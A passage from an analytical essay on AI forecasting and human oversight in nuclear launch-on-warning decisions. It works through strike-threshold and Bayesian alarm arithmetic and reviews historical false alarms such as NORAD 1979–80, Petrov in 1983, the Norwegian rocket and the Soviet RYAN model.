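The figure itself is suspect. A forecaster's 90 per cent is accurate if about ninety of every hundred events given that probability happen. Weather forecasters can check this, but Deeks and colleagues point out that states have recognised relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and that these differed so much that comparing them may be pointless. States also threaten attacks they don't intend to make, as Iraq did when it moved troops towards Kuwait during the 1990s. A program that finds correlations in such a small and varied record could easily produce a figure of 90 per cent, but nobody could show that it was right.

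Deeks and colleagues would have the program list its evidence, such as satellite images of troop movements, stockpiles of weapons and the other state's past behaviour. Leaders could then add what they knew and notice what was missing. This would help, though a list of inputs doesn't show whether the other state is planning an attack or fears one. The list may be most useful for showing that the program has no more evidence than a human analyst would have had. The legal case would then rest on that evidence, and the program's percentage would add little.

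Roscini discusses a proposal by Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard to widen the legal definition of imminence if AI can foresee attacks better than people can. Suppose a program analyses an erratic head of state's personality, history and weapons, and predicts that he will eventually attack a neighbour. On this view, the neighbour might lawfully remove him first to prevent a war. Roscini replies that the proposal confuses a probability with a certainty. International politics has far more variables than any program could take into account, unlike chess, which has two players and fixed rules.

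His other reply holds even if the prediction is perfect. Self-defence must be necessary, so a state has to show that nothing short of force could have prevented the attack. If a program predicted an attack a year ahead, the threatened state would have a year for negotiation, sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. Earlier warning would therefore make a first strike harder to justify.

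## When obeying or overriding a warning is the better bet

A leader who receives a warning risks either striking when no attack is coming or waiting when one is. The better choice depends on how likely the attack is and how much worse one mistake would be than the other. Simple arithmetic gives the probability of attack above which striking is the better bet.

### The strike threshold

Let p be the chance that the attack is real, F the loss from striking when no attack is coming, and W the extra loss from waiting when an attack is coming. W includes only losses that a strike would have prevented, so it excludes a city that the incoming warheads will destroy either way.

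Striking costs F if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Waiting costs W if the alarm is true, so its expected cost is p × W. Striking is better only if

p × W > (1 − p) × F,

which is the same as

p > F / (F + W).

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If W is a tenth of F, it is 91 per cent.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's classic version as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with W and H with F gives the strike threshold.

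Two assumptions behind the medical rule may not hold here. The rule assumes that no further tests are available, but a president may still have time to wait for the radar. It also treats the probability and the losses as independent of each other. That is reasonable once missiles are in the air, because nothing the president does will change whether the enemy launched them. It is less reasonable for a pre-emptive strike, because an enemy that notices the preparations may decide to fire first, so preparing to strike can raise p.

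### What one alarm is worth

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. When the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is only about 9 per cent, because attacks are so rare that false alarms outnumber true ones by about ten to one.

Over a million days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms on the 999,900 quiet days. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms would be real, so after one alarm p is about 9 per cent.

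A second sensor that is just as good, and whose errors are unrelated to the first's, would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks but only one of the 1,000 false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, p is therefore about 99 per cent. If the second detects nothing, p falls from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. This is the reasoning behind the American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree, and it is why waiting a few minutes for the radar can help so much.

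An officer may also find evidence against the alarm. For example, the enemy's leaders may be sitting in the open at a public ceremony, which the officer judges 20 times more likely if the alarm is false than if it is real. After two alarms, the odds of a real attack are 98 to 1. Dividing by 20 lowers them to about 5 to 1, a probability (p) of 83 per cent. After one alarm, the same evidence lowers p from 9 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

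| Evidence | Chance the attack is real | Better choice if W equals F (threshold 50%) | Better choice if W is a tenth of F (threshold 91%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One alarm | 9% | Wait | Wait |
| One alarm, plus the contrary evidence | 0.5% | Wait | Wait |
| Two independent alarms | 99% | Strike | Strike |
| Two independent alarms, plus the contrary evidence | 83% | Strike | Wait |

In the last row, two advisers could agree on every fact and still give opposite advice, because one thinks losing the silo-based missiles would be as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake and the other thinks it would be a tenth as bad.

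The answer also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. A daily chance of 1 in 10,000 is about 3.6 per cent a year, which is fairly pessimistic. If the daily chance were one in a million, even two independent alarms would raise the probability of an attack to only about 50 per cent. In a crisis, a leader might put the daily chance at 1 in 100, and a single alarm from the same sensor would bring p to 91 per cent.

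NORAD's procedures once took international tension into account when assessing warnings of an attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Blair's account that NORAD gave strategic intelligence the same weight as satellite or radar data, and that any two of the three could justify high confidence in an attack. High tension and one false alarm might therefore have been enough to justify that confidence. It makes sense to take a crisis into account, but equal weighting ignored the fact that high tension is much weaker evidence of an attack than a radar track.

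### When a veto is worth having

Imagine a machine that will strike after an alarm unless a person vetoes it. Let c be the chance that the person vetoes a false alarm, and a the chance that they veto a true one. The veto saves F when it stops a mistaken strike and costs W when it stops a justified one. On average it helps if (1 − p) × c × F is greater than p × a × W, or

c/a > pW / ((1 − p)F).

The ratio c/a measures how well the person can tell false alarms from true ones. An officer who would veto 90 per cent of false alarms and 5 per cent of true ones has a ratio of 18. If W equals F, the veto reduces the expected loss after one alarm as long as the ratio exceeds about 0.1, as it easily does here. After two independent alarms the ratio must exceed 98, so the same officer's veto does harm. It raises the expected loss from about 1 per cent of F to about 5 per cent, nearly all of which would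 come from dismissing real attacks.

An officer who stops 90 per cent of false alarms is worth having at that point only if the officer vetoes fewer than one real attack in 109. Nobody could show that an officer meets this standard, since no warning crew has faced a real nuclear missile attack. The standard is much lower if waiting does less harm. When W is a tenth of F, a ratio of about 10 is enough, and the officer is useful even after two alarms.

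The argument against relying on hunches is therefore strongest when independent sensors already agree and waiting would do great harm, and weak when the warning comes from a single source.

The favourable result after one alarm depends on a required ratio so low that an officer who vetoed by coin toss, or vetoed everything, would meet it. Almost any veto looks good compared with letting the machine strike when the chance of an attack is 9 per cent. If W equals F, the machine shouldn't strike after one alarm at all. Even if the officer examines the alarm and lets it stand, p rises only to about 48 per cent, still below the threshold. Setting the machine correctly would be a better safeguard than adding the officer.

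### Why the reviewer needs evidence of their own

Someone who sees only the word "attack" on a screen sees the same thing whether the alarm is true or false. They will veto true and false alarms equally often, so c/a is 1 and their opinion does not change p. They may still help by remembering that attacks are rare, if the machine's designers forgot. But to add evidence they need the raw data, another sensor or knowledge that didn't come through the computer, as the officers had when the training tape ran in 1979.

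In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose measuring the human's contribution as the share of uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's output is known. The score is 0 if the output fully determines the action and 1 if the two are unrelated. They applied the measure to a model of a weapon that classifies objects as targets but leaves the final decision to the operator, and found that the human's contribution was often low.

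This is a useful way to detect an empty approval, but a high score doesn't mean that the operator has good judgement. An operator who decided on each target by tossing a coin would score 1. The ratio c/a would reveal this, but calculating it requires knowing which alarms were false.

Sensors can also be only partly independent, and even a rare shared fault can lower p substantially. In the worked example, if one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause, such as a software fault, that also triggers the second sensor, two alarms give a p of about 49 per cent, rather than the 99 per cent for fully independent sensors. If only one in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms has a shared cause, p is 90 per cent.

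People tend to treat overlapping advice as separate confirmation, a mistake that economists call "correlation neglect" and that experiments have found repeatedly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. One flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5 per cent, and a second, independent flag raises it to 83.1 per cent. But if the AI has mostly analysed the same X-ray as the doctor, its agreement adds little.

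A president could easily make this mistake. If software recommends a strike and a commander recommends the same after reading its output, the commander's advice is not independent evidence of an attack. A president who treats it as independent will believe that an attack is 99 per cent likely when the evidence supports only 9 per cent.

Amin and colleagues model people who make this error and find that accurate advice can leave them worse off than no advice. When the AI's information overlaps heavily with the person's, the best option is always for either the person or the machine to decide alone, without the AI advising the person. This would be uncomfortable for governments that promise a human decision informed by AI. The model assumes that people never learn to discount repeated evidence, though training might teach them to. A more accurate AI would not by itself reduce the overlap if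 it drew on the same pool of information.

According to Byun and Wilder's *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), a decision-maker can combine human and AI judgments in a way that guarantees an improvement if their errors are negatively correlated, meaning that the two tend to err in opposite directions. An organisation choosing who should check a warning system might therefore do better with someone whose mistakes differ from the machine's than with the person with the best overall record.

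### Forces that can survive an attack

A country with submarines hidden at sea can retaliate after the warheads land. It still suffers terribly, but it loses less by waiting, so W is smaller and the threshold is higher. If W is a hundredth of F, the threshold is just over 99 per cent, and even with the two independent alarms in the example, the probability of a real attack is slightly below it.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) opposes keeping missiles ready for launch on warning because this makes a mistaken launch more likely. It also sees no appreciable national security benefit in the option, which amounts to putting W close to zero. If that is right, hardly any warning could justify firing before impact. However, surviving weapons are of little use without someone to order their launch. A study summarised by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) concluded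 that enough of the American system would survive to ensure massive retaliation, even if it came late.

Other people have put W much higher. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), Davis describes the argument that striking first must bring a military advantage. He imagines an adviser telling the president that the country's only real chance of survival is to attack pre-emptively and hope to paralyse the enemy's command system. A president who accepted this might think W was larger than F. If it were 20 times as large, the threshold would be below 5 per cent, and a single alarm would be enough to reach it.

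AI could change W even for a country that uses no software in its launch decisions. Lin points out that AI combined with advanced sensors might help an adversary find that country's submarines, which would make a disarming first strike more tempting. The country would then have more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an attack, and both changes favour striking early.

The same formula applies to responses milder than a strike, such as sending crews to their stations, which does little harm if the alarm is false. If a needless alert is a hundredth as harmful as being caught unprepared, the threshold is about 1 per cent. An alert may therefore be right when there is a 9 per cent chance that the warning is real, even though a strike would be reckless.

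*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) turns this into a procedure for intelligence analysts. With each new signal, the analyst updates the probability that an attack has reached a given stage, then chooses between alerting the decision-maker now and waiting for more evidence, allowing for the time a response would need. Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the method to the run-up to Pearl Harbor. The Japanese fleet's radio silence was very informative, but analysts misinterpreted it at the time. The probability of each possible attack was still fairly low, but the consequences were serious enough that a warning might have been valuable. An alert is somewhat riskier in a nuclear crisis, because the other side may take it for preparation to attack.

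### Why nobody can calculate the odds for intentions

All these calculations need a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. Engineers can estimate both for a missile sensor, but a program that forecasts nuclear attacks between nuclear-armed states has no known detection rate, because no such attack has ever happened.

The false-alarm rate is hard to estimate even though nearly every day is quiet, because the rate that matters is the one during a crisis, and there have been few of those. Suppose that a program had correctly forecast no attack in ten past crises. Barrett and colleagues use a standard statistical method to put an upper limit on the rate of something that has never happened. For these ten crises, the method gives an upper limit of 26 per cent on the false-alarm rate, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a warning from even a program that detected every real attack would raise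 a leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 10 per cent to only 30 per cent. The true false-alarm rate might be far lower, but ten crises are too few to establish that.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) found little direct evidence from which to estimate the probability of nuclear war, and said that the importance of human intentions and perceptions adds to the uncertainty. Often the only information available is expert judgment. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck call probabilities based on so little evidence "fuzzy" and ask how a prudent decision-maker should treat that fuzziness when the result might be an accidental nuclear attack.

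An analyst can still put an estimate into a model. Blum and Paté-Cornell's method treats the adversary's intentions as uncertain, and the analyst has to supply the starting probabilities. The method then updates them consistently as new signals come in. It can't be used to check whether the starting probabilities were any good, and in a case without precedents the answer may depend mostly on them.

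### Models of nuclear war by mistake

Several researchers have nevertheless tried to estimate how often false alarms would lead to war. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), Barbara Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, built an early model of the warning system after a series of false alarms at NORAD. In *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), Wallace, Crissey and Sennott used NORAD's data to study a long crisis in which the superpowers had adopted launch on warning. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of such crises, but they did not estimate how often these crises would happen.

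Barrett and colleagues included that step in a more detailed model of war between the United States and Russia. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to disaster. In the model, false alarms occur at random, at the rates NORAD recorded between 1977 and 1983. The model assumes that a crisis most likely happens once in 50 years and lasts 13 to 30 days. In calm periods both satellite and radar must indicate an attack, but in a crisis a single alarm may be enough if staff cannot explain it in time. The researchers ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain figure from a range.

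| Estimated chance per year of a launch in response to a false alarm | If leaders might launch even in calm periods | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both countries lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

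The submarine result is the most relevant to human oversight. Missiles fired from further away take longer to arrive, which gives staff more time to explain a false alarm before anyone has to decide. The benefit of lower alert is a less informative result, because the model assumes that a country at lowered alert would not launch in response to a false alarm.

The ranges are very wide, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to the trends than to particular values. NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s, so the model uses old figures. It also assumes that Russia's system works much like America's. History doesn't narrow the estimates much, because 37 years without such a war would justify rejecting only a mean estimate above about 8 per cent a year.

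The leader's decision is the least certain step in the model. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. A Norwegian rocket caused it in 1995, and Russia did not launch. They treated every launch probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before updating on this case, which gives an average probability of one in three. Someone who started by assuming that leaders are very reluctant to launch would get a far lower figure from the same evidence. The model therefore can't be used to establish how far a human decision protects against false alarms, because the result depends largely on the starting assumption.

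In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, divided the path to war into an initial event, a crisis, the first use of nuclear weapons and escalation to full-scale war. His estimate covered only crises like the one over Cuba, so he regarded it as a lower bound. He has put the risk of deterrence failing from all causes at around 1 per cent a year. Lundgren, in *What Are the Odds* (2013), estimated that there was a more than even chance of nuclear war in the first 66 years of the nuclear age, or slightly over 1 per cent a year.

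The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring than it looks because they rest partly on the same evidence. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman and much of their warning model from Marsh and Wallace. This is a problem for regulation based on such estimates, like the limit on the probability of an accidental launch that Saltini and Pan (2024) propose in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*.

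### Whether the losses belong on one scale

The threshold requires F and W to be comparable, which many people will doubt. F consists largely of deaths, first abroad and then at home, while W consists mostly of lost weapons and perhaps a lost government. A leader who gives little weight to foreign lives will get a smaller F, and therefore a lower threshold, from the same evidence.

Djulbegovic and colleagues account for patients' values by letting them weigh the harm of treatment more or less heavily than the harm of the disease. A patient who especially fears bleeding should require a higher probability of a clot before taking a blood thinner. That patient would bear either harm, whereas most of the people who would die in a nuclear war have no say in the weights. The second part of the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) warns that an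 analysis can be biased if it fails to reflect the values of the people a decision affects. The National Academies had already concluded that risk analysis cannot dictate decisions, which also depend on preferences and attitudes to risk.

A more basic objection is that killing millions of people by mistake is a different kind of wrong from failing to prevent a loss, and that the two can't be weighed against each other. Someone who believes this may refuse to fire before the warheads land, whatever the sensors indicate. That position is consistent, and the country loses relatively little by waiting if its submarines would survive the attack.

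A government that plans to launch on warning cannot avoid comparing the loss from waiting during a real attack (W) with the loss from firing on a false alarm (F). Anyone prepared to fire without being certain of an attack has already made that comparison, even if they have never put numbers on it. A president who would launch at an 83 per cent probability of attack is treating W as at least a fifth of F, and advisers could ask in peacetime whether the president believes this.

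## Nuclear false alarms and the Soviet computer model of an American attack

No American president is known to have had to weigh a missile warning in this way, because officers at the command posts rejected each false alarm first. Declassified memoranda and first-hand accounts describe how they did so, but are less complete on the Soviet side. The table covers the five best-known alarms. SAC stands for Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles at the time.

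| Alarm | What the equipment indicated | Time available | What spoke against it | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thule, October 1960 | Radar echoes resembling missiles | About 15 minutes | No predicted impact points | NORAD and SAC treated it as false |
| NORAD, November 1979 | An all-out Soviet attack | A few minutes for the nearest submarine missiles | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
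| NORAD, June 1980 | Two missiles, then 200, then other numbers | A few minutes for the nearest submarine missiles | Sensors detected nothing, and the command posts' numbers differed | Bomber crews started their engines |
| Soviet satellite centre, September 1983 | Five missiles from the United States | Up to about 30 minutes | Too few missiles, and none visible in the satellite pictures | The duty officer reported a false alarm |
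| Northern Norway, January 1995 | One real rocket, flying north | Perhaps 5 to 15 minutes, had it been a submarine missile | Norway had announced the launch | Disputed |

### From moon echoes to a simulated war

The missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later it picked up echoes from the moon that looked like a possible missile threat. In *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Wright (2015) recounts the popular version, in which NORAD received signals of a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues give a less dramatic account in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a secret history written for the Pentagon in 1975. They report that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. Engineers later added filters to remove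 the moon's echoes.

Both versions may be true. A figure of 99.9 per cent could only describe how well the echoes matched what the designers expected missiles to look like, and the designers hadn't allowed for the moon. Warning satellites didn't exist yet, so staff had no second kind of sensor and relied on an inconsistency in the radar's own output. They could also recover from a mistake because, as Wainstein and colleagues point out, SAC could launch its bombers on an ambiguous warning and call them back, which nobody could do with missiles.

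On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live displays during what the U.S. Space Force describes as a test of new software on an offline backup system. The screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained what followed in a memorandum to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within sixty seconds that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the infrared satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's own assessment.

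Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter in a secret memorandum that they did not, and that no nuclear-armed aircraft took part. Brown had an interest in reassuring Carter, but the memorandum was secret and Carter could check what it said.

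Brown's account also weakens Lin's claim that an AI system would almost certainly have taken this alarm for a real attack. The simulated data entered downstream of the sensors, so the raw sensor data contradicted it. Neither software nor a person could have noticed this from NORAD's processed picture alone, but software with a direct line to the satellites could have made the same comparison as the officers. That comparison was possible largely because someone had decided to run separate lines from the sensors to the command posts.

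Brown assured Carter that new rules had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data entered the live system as real on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes one case to a computer that processed a simulated target as a real one, and the other to a switch in the wrong position at a ground station in Australia. A general was watching both tests, and staff caught the errors at once.

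About a week after that, the sensors detected real missiles. A Soviet crew had fired four from near the Kuril Islands during training, and the predicted landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), the conference ended after five minutes, once trackers had established that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka. A second sensor would only have confirmed that the missiles existed, so the officers had to wait to see where they went.

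### The chip that turned zeros into twos

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In early summer 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Brown described the results to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Early on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200, and in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The numbers kept changing for about half an hour. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed. NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, never showed anything unusual.

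Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern expected of an attack, and they differed between command posts. A well-made forgery or a subtler fault might have produced a plausible pattern and the same numbers at every post, as the simulated attack had in November, but the sensors would still have detected nothing.

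There were also human and procedural errors that night. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, because the conference had triggered its launch. In *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper for the Joint Staff, Budura (1980) notes that Atlantic Command wrongly reported signs of submarine-launched missiles during the conference. The fault returned on 6 June. A software trap installed to catch it failed, and SAC's crews started their engines again. SAC then required its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft.

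Brzezinski may have come closer to acting on a false warning than any of the duty officers. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces the account he gave Robert Gates, later the defense secretary. Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say the other warning systems showed no launches.

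Gates blamed an exercise tape, and the National Security Archive dated the call to Brzezinski to November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which seems more likely because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. Washington time and the faulty chip could have produced the reported figure of 2,200. If so, officers who could see the sensor displays suspected a false alarm from the start, while Brzezinski, the president's closest security adviser, had only a telephone report and was preparing to recommend retaliation. A president woken in the night would be in much the same position.

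These successes worried some of the people involved. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Brown wanted to make sure repeated false alarms would not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers recognised the June error, and wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

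The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the outcome might have been worse if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the computer faults, since the sensors would then have detected launches too. In March 1980, test data entered the live system and real Soviet missiles set off a threat conference within ten days of each other, which suggests that such a coincidence was plausible.

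### Stanislav Petrov

According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the best-known Soviet alarm occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, during a period of high tension with the West. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the centre south of Moscow that ran the Soviet early-warning satellites. A computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more.

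Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs what happened next in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). The software classed the signals as a missile attack and automatically sent the alarm up the chain. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and programs and found no fault. But the operators could also view the satellite images, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the next command centre that he judged the alarm false. A commission reportedly found later that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

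Petrov gave several reasons of varying quality for his judgement. The main one, according to Physics Today, was that five missiles were too few. This was strong evidence against an all-out attack but weaker evidence against an accidental launch. However, Podvig cites a Soviet insider's view that the leadership might not have retaliated for a single missile anyway.

He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only nine months earlier and had given false alarms before. That was a good reason to give any alarm less weight, but he would have had the same reason to doubt a true one.

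Accounts of the incident often add that ground radar detected nothing. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimated that radars on the Soviet border gave about 13 minutes' warning of intercontinental missiles, compared with about 30 minutes once the satellites and newer radars were working. On those estimates, Petrov should have expected the border radars to show nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes, whether or not missiles were coming. The lack of radar detections could hardly justify his first report, though it could reassure him afterwards.

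The pictures may have been his best evidence, because they bypassed the program that had gone wrong. They were not a second sensor in the American sense, since they came from the same satellites as the alarm.

Chatham House quotes Petrov as trusting his "gut feeling", and he later called his judgement a 50-50 guess at best. If he thought the odds were even, his report was much more definite than his belief, and his superiors had no way of knowing that.

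Podvig thinks it extremely unlikely that a war would have followed if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. At least three command centres stood above Petrov's: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. The alarm apparently reached all of them automatically, so he could not have stopped it, and only the General Staff could have set a response in motion. Even with the political leadership's approval, it could have issued at most a "preliminary command", which connected the communication lines for a launch order. These lines did not work in peacetime. The Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before sending the launch order itself.

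The Advisory Board thought that Soviet leaders might have no more than ten minutes to respond to a surprise attack, and that the general secretary alone might order a launch if time was very short. In some exercises, Soviet crews fired silo-based missiles within three minutes of the order. Podvig thinks the general secretary almost certainly could not act alone. He explains that Soviet planners had considered launch on warning and rejected it, partly because their radars could not detect missiles early enough, though he concedes that it was technically possible.

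Podvig had better access to Soviet participants than the American reviewers did, so his account of the procedure is probably more reliable. But hardly any documents on Soviet nuclear accidents exist, and he has become slightly more cautious. In a 2022 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he wrote that officers higher up would certainly have recognised the alarm as false, but by 2025 he called this likely.

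On this account, Petrov never had a veto. He provided evidence: a second opinion from someone who had looked at the pictures and knew the system's faults. His opinion was valuable, and giving it took courage because the designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment.

A Russian officer in the same position today might have more influence over the decision to launch. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedure has changed little. But his reassurance about 1983 depends largely on the wait for explosions before retaliating, and a real move to launch on warning would remove that wait.

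### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It rose to about 1,500 kilometres. The Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula detected it, and by all indications the system generated an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators, and the rocket was much larger than anything previously fired from the site.

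The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal through which Russian leaders confer and authorise the preliminary command. Podvig doubts that he did. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals, and there is some evidence that aides demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after the launch. No account of the incident describes Yeltsin issuing the preliminary command.

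In their estimates of accidental war, Barrett and colleagues used the rocket as their only case of a leader considering a launch. If Podvig is right, they had no such case. Removing the rocket would raise their average estimate of the chance of a launch from one in three to one in two, because only their starting assumption would remain.

Whatever Yeltsin did, the useful information in this case was in a letter from Norway announcing a scientific launch. A better radar or a calmer officer could not have supplied that information. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

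### RYAN and the number 40

The alarms all concerned missiles supposedly in the air, whereas the Soviet programme RYAN was meant to predict an American attack before it began. It is the closest known case of a machine informing a decision to strike first. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and American documents often call it VRYAN, with an extra letter for "surprise". Soviet intelligence officers abroad collected signs of preparations for war, while a computer model in Moscow compared the strength of the two superpowers.

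The Advisory Board's description of the model comes largely from reports by intelligence sources. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into service in 1979, after reportedly telling the Politburo that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model. The database held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and other government bodies supplied secret figures, such as those for the state budget and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received the results monthly.

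The program rated Soviet power on a scale where American power was 100. The experts believed the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60, and they wanted 70 for a margin. By 1984 the result had fallen to 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The review also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of the result falling below 40. Censors removed the words that introduce this claim, so readers can't tell who made it or how much the Board trusted the source.

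The Board could not establish how much the model influenced the Politburo. The model apparently had no connection to military plans, and the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its results. The Board suspected that the leaders still took the numbers seriously, because nearly all of them had trained as engineers and the model looked scientific.

At best, a result of 45 measured strength. KGB analysts turned it into a warning by adding their own assumption that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. No amount of data on budgets and labour could test that assumption, but there was some historical evidence against it, since the United States had held a much greater nuclear lead in the 1950s without attacking.

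In June 1980 American officers could check a strange number against the sensor display next to it. Reports from Soviet officers abroad might have provided a similar check on the Soviet model, but the fear behind the model also influenced the reports. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a major KGB conference that the Reagan administration was actively preparing for war, and the KGB then sent its officers to look for evidence of this. Some of them thought that rushed deadlines had produced poorly conceived requirements. According to the CIA monograph *A Cold War Conundrum*, memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the programme, and the KGB neglected its usual standards in collecting this intelligence.

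Some of the available information was also wrong or misleading. Soviet-bloc sources put the range of the new American Pershing II missile at 2,500 kilometres, enough to hit Moscow with about eight minutes' warning. Its real range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases in West Germany. The FBI told the Board that some double agents under American control had passed on material that could be taken to imply an intention to strike first. Nobody has shown whether any of this entered the model.

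Soviet doctrine made a mistaken forecast more dangerous. Military writers held that whichever side struck first with massed nuclear weapons would gain an overwhelming advantage, and a leader who believed this would be more willing to order a strike.

Historians still disagree vehemently about how frightened Soviet leaders were, according to the National Security Archive (2015), which fought for 12 years to have the Advisory Board's review released. In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies told the president that they strongly believed Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Advisory Board thought this far too confident and concluded that the fear had been real, and the Archive agrees. Even if the fear was real, the model might not have led to war. As far as anyone knows, the rating never fell below 40, so the case cannot show whether the Politburo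 would have acted on the model or ignored it.

The Board mainly criticised the American agencies for settling on one interpretation. It wanted analysts to weigh both how likely each serious possibility was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. This is close to the comparison behind the strike threshold, and in 1984 it would have favoured taking Soviet fear seriously even if propaganda was the more likely explanation.

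During a NATO exercise called Able Archer in November 1983, which rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. The American officers in charge had evidence of unusual Soviet activity and chose not to respond. The Board thought they had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Someone defending reliance on instinct could fairly cite this case, but the same restraint would have been very dangerous if the Soviet forces had been preparing to attack.

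### Perimeter and the people in the bunker

Soviet leaders also feared an attack that would kill them before they could order retaliation. One of their responses was Perimeter, a system that would use command missiles to transmit launch orders directly to the silos, bypassing any command posts the attack had destroyed.

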